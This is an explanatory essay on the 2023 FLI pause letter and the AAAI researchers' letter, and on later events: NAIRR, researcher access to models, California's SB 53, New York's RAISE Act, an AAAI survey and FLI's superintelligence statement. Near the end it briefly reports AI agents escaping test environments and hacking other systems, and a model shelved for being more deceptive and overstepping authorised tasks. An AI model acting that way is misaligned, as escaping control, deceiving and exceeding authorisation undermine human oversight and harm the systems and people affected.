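Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several did not think it was realistic or even the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the pause letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory admitted they had not read the whole letter.

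These signatories of the call for a pause had signed mainly to get attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments, and said that regulators, not a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy if the letter publicised the risks and the proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed.

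Some did want the pause. Reiner considered stepping back "a particularly wise decision", and James Koppel, a software researcher, went further than FLI. He thought it unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4, and said even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue it. Everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

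Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and biased, and about three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. The timing may also have affected the answers. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already clear that the laboratories were not going to pause, and few people like to admit that they hoped for something that failed. Tegmark's remark in September may have been affected in the same way. Vardi and Baeza-Yates, however, described disagreements with the text itself, which hindsight would not easily produce.

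Judging by these findings, the two groups of signatories differed less than their letters did. Someone who signed FLI's letter to push regulators to act could have signed the AAAI letter for the same reason, and this may have been true of Selman. But many of those interviewed wanted much stricter rules than the AAAI signatories had asked for. None of them thought AI could be left entirely to the free market. Rosman suggested banning models above a certain size in some domains and restricting public access to the largest ones. Vardi and Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, raised the possibility of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

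## What became of the letter's requests

By late 2026 governments and companies had done some of what the AAAI signatories asked for. This is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because many other people wanted the same things and some of the work had started before April 2023. For the main requests, no official or legislator seems to have credited the letter when setting up a programme or drafting a bill, which would be stronger evidence, and several of the requests have a better-documented origin.

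### Public resources for research on large models

The signatories wanted governments to give scientists enough resources for research on large-scale models. In the United States, the closest match is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, data, AI models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with help from companies. These included NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026).

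In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which will coordinate the partners, run a national portal and turn the useful parts of the NAIRR pilot into a lasting programme. By NSF's count, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private-sector partners. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

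The San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will lead the operations centre, is to receive $35 million over five years for staff, services and coordination. Companies, federal agencies and universities provide the computing power. The federal task force that designed the NAIRR estimated that a full-sized version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. No law specifically establishes the programme. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to do so, which would make it harder for a later administration to let the programme lapse.

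NAIRR is also broader than what the signatories requested. One of its goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust", but it also supports scientists who use AI as a tool in fields such as fusion energy, materials science and public health. A project that uses AI to look for a better battery counts towards the 800, though it adds little to what is known about how large models behave. The totals therefore don't measure how much research on large models NAIRR has made possible.

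The plan for NAIRR was already well advanced when the AAAI letter's signatories supported it in April 2023. Congress had ordered a study of the idea at the start of 2021, and the task force published its design in January 2023. Two of the signatories, Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, had led a 2019 roadmap for American AI research that called for a national AI infrastructure. They may well have helped bring NAIRR about, but through that roadmap rather than the letter.

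### Access to company models

NAIRR's corporate partners provide some of the access to company models that the signatories wanted for university researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programmes that give outside researchers free credit to use their models, and OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per application.

Researchers can use this kind of credit to send a model thousands of questions and analyse the answers, which is often enough to measure errors or look for bias. The credit does not let them inspect the model's internal workings or training data, or test models the company has not yet released. The company also decides who gets the credit. Researchers can inspect models directly when developers publish them in full, but the strongest models are not published this way.

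AAAI's own researchers did not think the problem was solved. In 2025 the society published a report on the future of AI research by a panel that Francesca Rossi, then its president, had convened. In the chapter on ethics and safety, the panel pointed out that universities are not developing the leading models, and asked whether academics need much larger computing budgets and whether partnerships with companies could help or would create too large a conflict of interest (AAAI, 2025). The 2023 letter had recommended such collaboration without mentioning that researchers who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid annoying it.

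In the autumn of 2026 companies gave much deeper access to a different group, the independent evaluators who check their safety claims. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

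None of these four organisations is a university, and the arrangements do little to help a professor study questions such as how a model treats job applicants. The arrangements are closer to the outside checks FLI asked for in the pause letter. But FLI wanted independent experts to oversee safety protocols shared by all the laboratories, whereas each company has chosen its own evaluators and negotiated its own terms.

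### Laws on publishing safety information

The signatories also wanted companies to share information about their work on safety and fairness. Two large American states are making part of this a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage severe risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

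New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

The signatories of the AAAI letter asked companies to share information voluntarily, and under these laws a company that refuses can face a fine. But the California frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore comply fully without publishing anything about fairness or equity.

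The laws also apply to different people from those the signatories meant when they asked governments to regulate applications. Under California's SB 53, whether a developer must publish a framework depends on its revenue and on whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A hospital or bank that uses the model has no duties under the law. This makes SB 53 closer to FLI's approach, although it allows developers to train models of any size.

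The history of SB 53 is fairly clear, and the AAAI letter plays no visible part in it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and state senator Scott Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53. New York's governor then negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it close to California's law.

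### AAAI's conferences and its 2025 survey

The signatories had the most control over their requests to AAAI itself, such as adding sessions on responsibility and ethics to its main conferences. AAAI's annual conference already had a special track on safe and robust AI in February 2023, two months before the letter. The organisers renamed it "safe, robust and responsible AI" in 2024, and in 2025 they held a track on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. AAAI had also run a separate conference on AI, ethics and society with the Association for Computing Machinery since 2018.

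The later tracks fit the letter's request, but conferences that AAAI does not run were changing too. Rossi wrote in the introduction to the 2025 panel report that ethics and safety had become central themes "in all major AI conferences". This change probably had field-wide causes, such as the arrival of ChatGPT.

The panel report is the fullest account of what AAAI's leaders and members thought two years after the letter. Rossi chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on 17 topics from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Counting Rossi, eight of the letter's nineteen signatories were on the panel. The ethics and safety chapter, however, had two chairs who had signed the pause letter, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell. They concluded that the risks had become more urgent and that technical and regulatory means to deal with them were still lacking.

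AAAI also invited its whole community to answer a survey, and 475 people did. About a fifth were students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, and just over half were in North America. On ethics and safety, 72% favoured technical research as a way of making AI safer and 61% favoured regulation. About 58% were concerned that research on AI ethics lacked resources, which suggests that the shortage the signatories wanted governments to fix had persisted.

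The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to TechSpot, 70% opposed halting research on AGI until full safety mechanisms exist. But 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes the panel's summary of the answers as "cautious yet forward-moving" and in favour of "collaborative and responsible development". This wording is very close to that of the 2023 letter, but it is a generous reading of answers that respondents mostly chose from a fixed set. Public ownership of AGI would also be a far more drastic policy than anything in the letter.

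The 70% opposed a broader halt than the pause FLI had requested. FLI had asked for at least six months without training runs larger than GPT-4's, while the survey question covered all research aimed at AGI, for as long as it takes to achieve full control, which may be impossible. A person could easily support FLI's pause and oppose the broader halt. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that the majority either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one. If so, some of the 70% might have accepted a halt they believed could be enforced.

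Thomas Dietterich, who signed the AAAI letter and sat on the panel, has criticised a different survey on similar grounds. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The AAAI question may have had the opposite effect, since a demand for full control sounds unreasonable to most engineers.

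Another problem with the sample is that people chose whether to take part and which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and only 31% chose embodied AI, which concerns robots and other systems that act in the physical world. Alan Mackworth, another signatory, chaired the chapter on embodied AI, which includes a warning to keep this bias in mind. If AGI had attracted as few people as embodied AI, the 70% figure would be based on fewer than 150 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

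The survey is decent evidence that an open-ended halt was unpopular among the AAAI members and associates who chose to answer in early 2025. It cannot show what AI researchers in general thought, or how many of them would have supported a six-month pause in 2023. It also predates the large advances of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### The pause and FLI's next statement

FLI's main request, a six-month pause, fares worse by the same test, because no leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the pause letter had no impact on the industry's pace. Several of FLI's other requests, such as outside checks and oversight of the most capable systems, have been partly met, but FLI should not automatically get credit for SB 53 or the new evaluators, any more than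 the AAAI signatories should.

The pause letter is easier to trace in the later debate than the AAAI letter. Conitzer and Russell cited it in the 2025 panel report as a sign that leading academics had become more willing to speculate about the future. They did not cite the AAAI letter, although AAAI published the report and eight of that letter's signatories were on the panel. The citation shows that people remembered the pause letter, but not that it changed a policy.

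On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much shorter appeal than the pause letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be kept safe and under control and the public firmly supports it. The pause letter had already suggested that developers should wait for confidence in a system's safety before building it. FLI has now made a similar condition its main request and dropped the six-month period.

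The prohibition would start later than the pause and could last much longer. It would not have stopped the next training run in 2025 unless that run was expected to produce superintelligence, which FLI describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely, as AI that outperforms people at "most" such tasks. The difference could matter a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether the prohibition covered its next model. FLI does not explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

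Russell, who signed the statement, said in the announcement that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The prohibition could be lifted, but it would work as a ban until both conditions were met. The answers to AAAI's survey suggest that researchers were far from agreeing about AGI, let alone superintelligence.

The public may be easier to persuade than the researchers. In a national poll that FLI released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. At most 30% of those who answered AAAI's question supported a halt to AGI research. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, and FLI has an interest in the result of its poll.

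None of the nineteen AAAI signatories is among the roughly 25 supporters whom the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named in its announcement. Selman or another of them could still have signed, since tens of thousands of people did. The statement's page has shown 71,390 signatures and FLI's list of open letters 134,015, perhaps because the counts date from different times.

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are closer to the loss of control FLI had warned about than to any concern the AAAI letter listed, except perhaps errors.

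That September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. There is no sign that either letter influenced the decision. FLI had wanted developers to establish that a system would be safe before they trained it, whereas OpenAI discovered the problem in a model it had already built. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.
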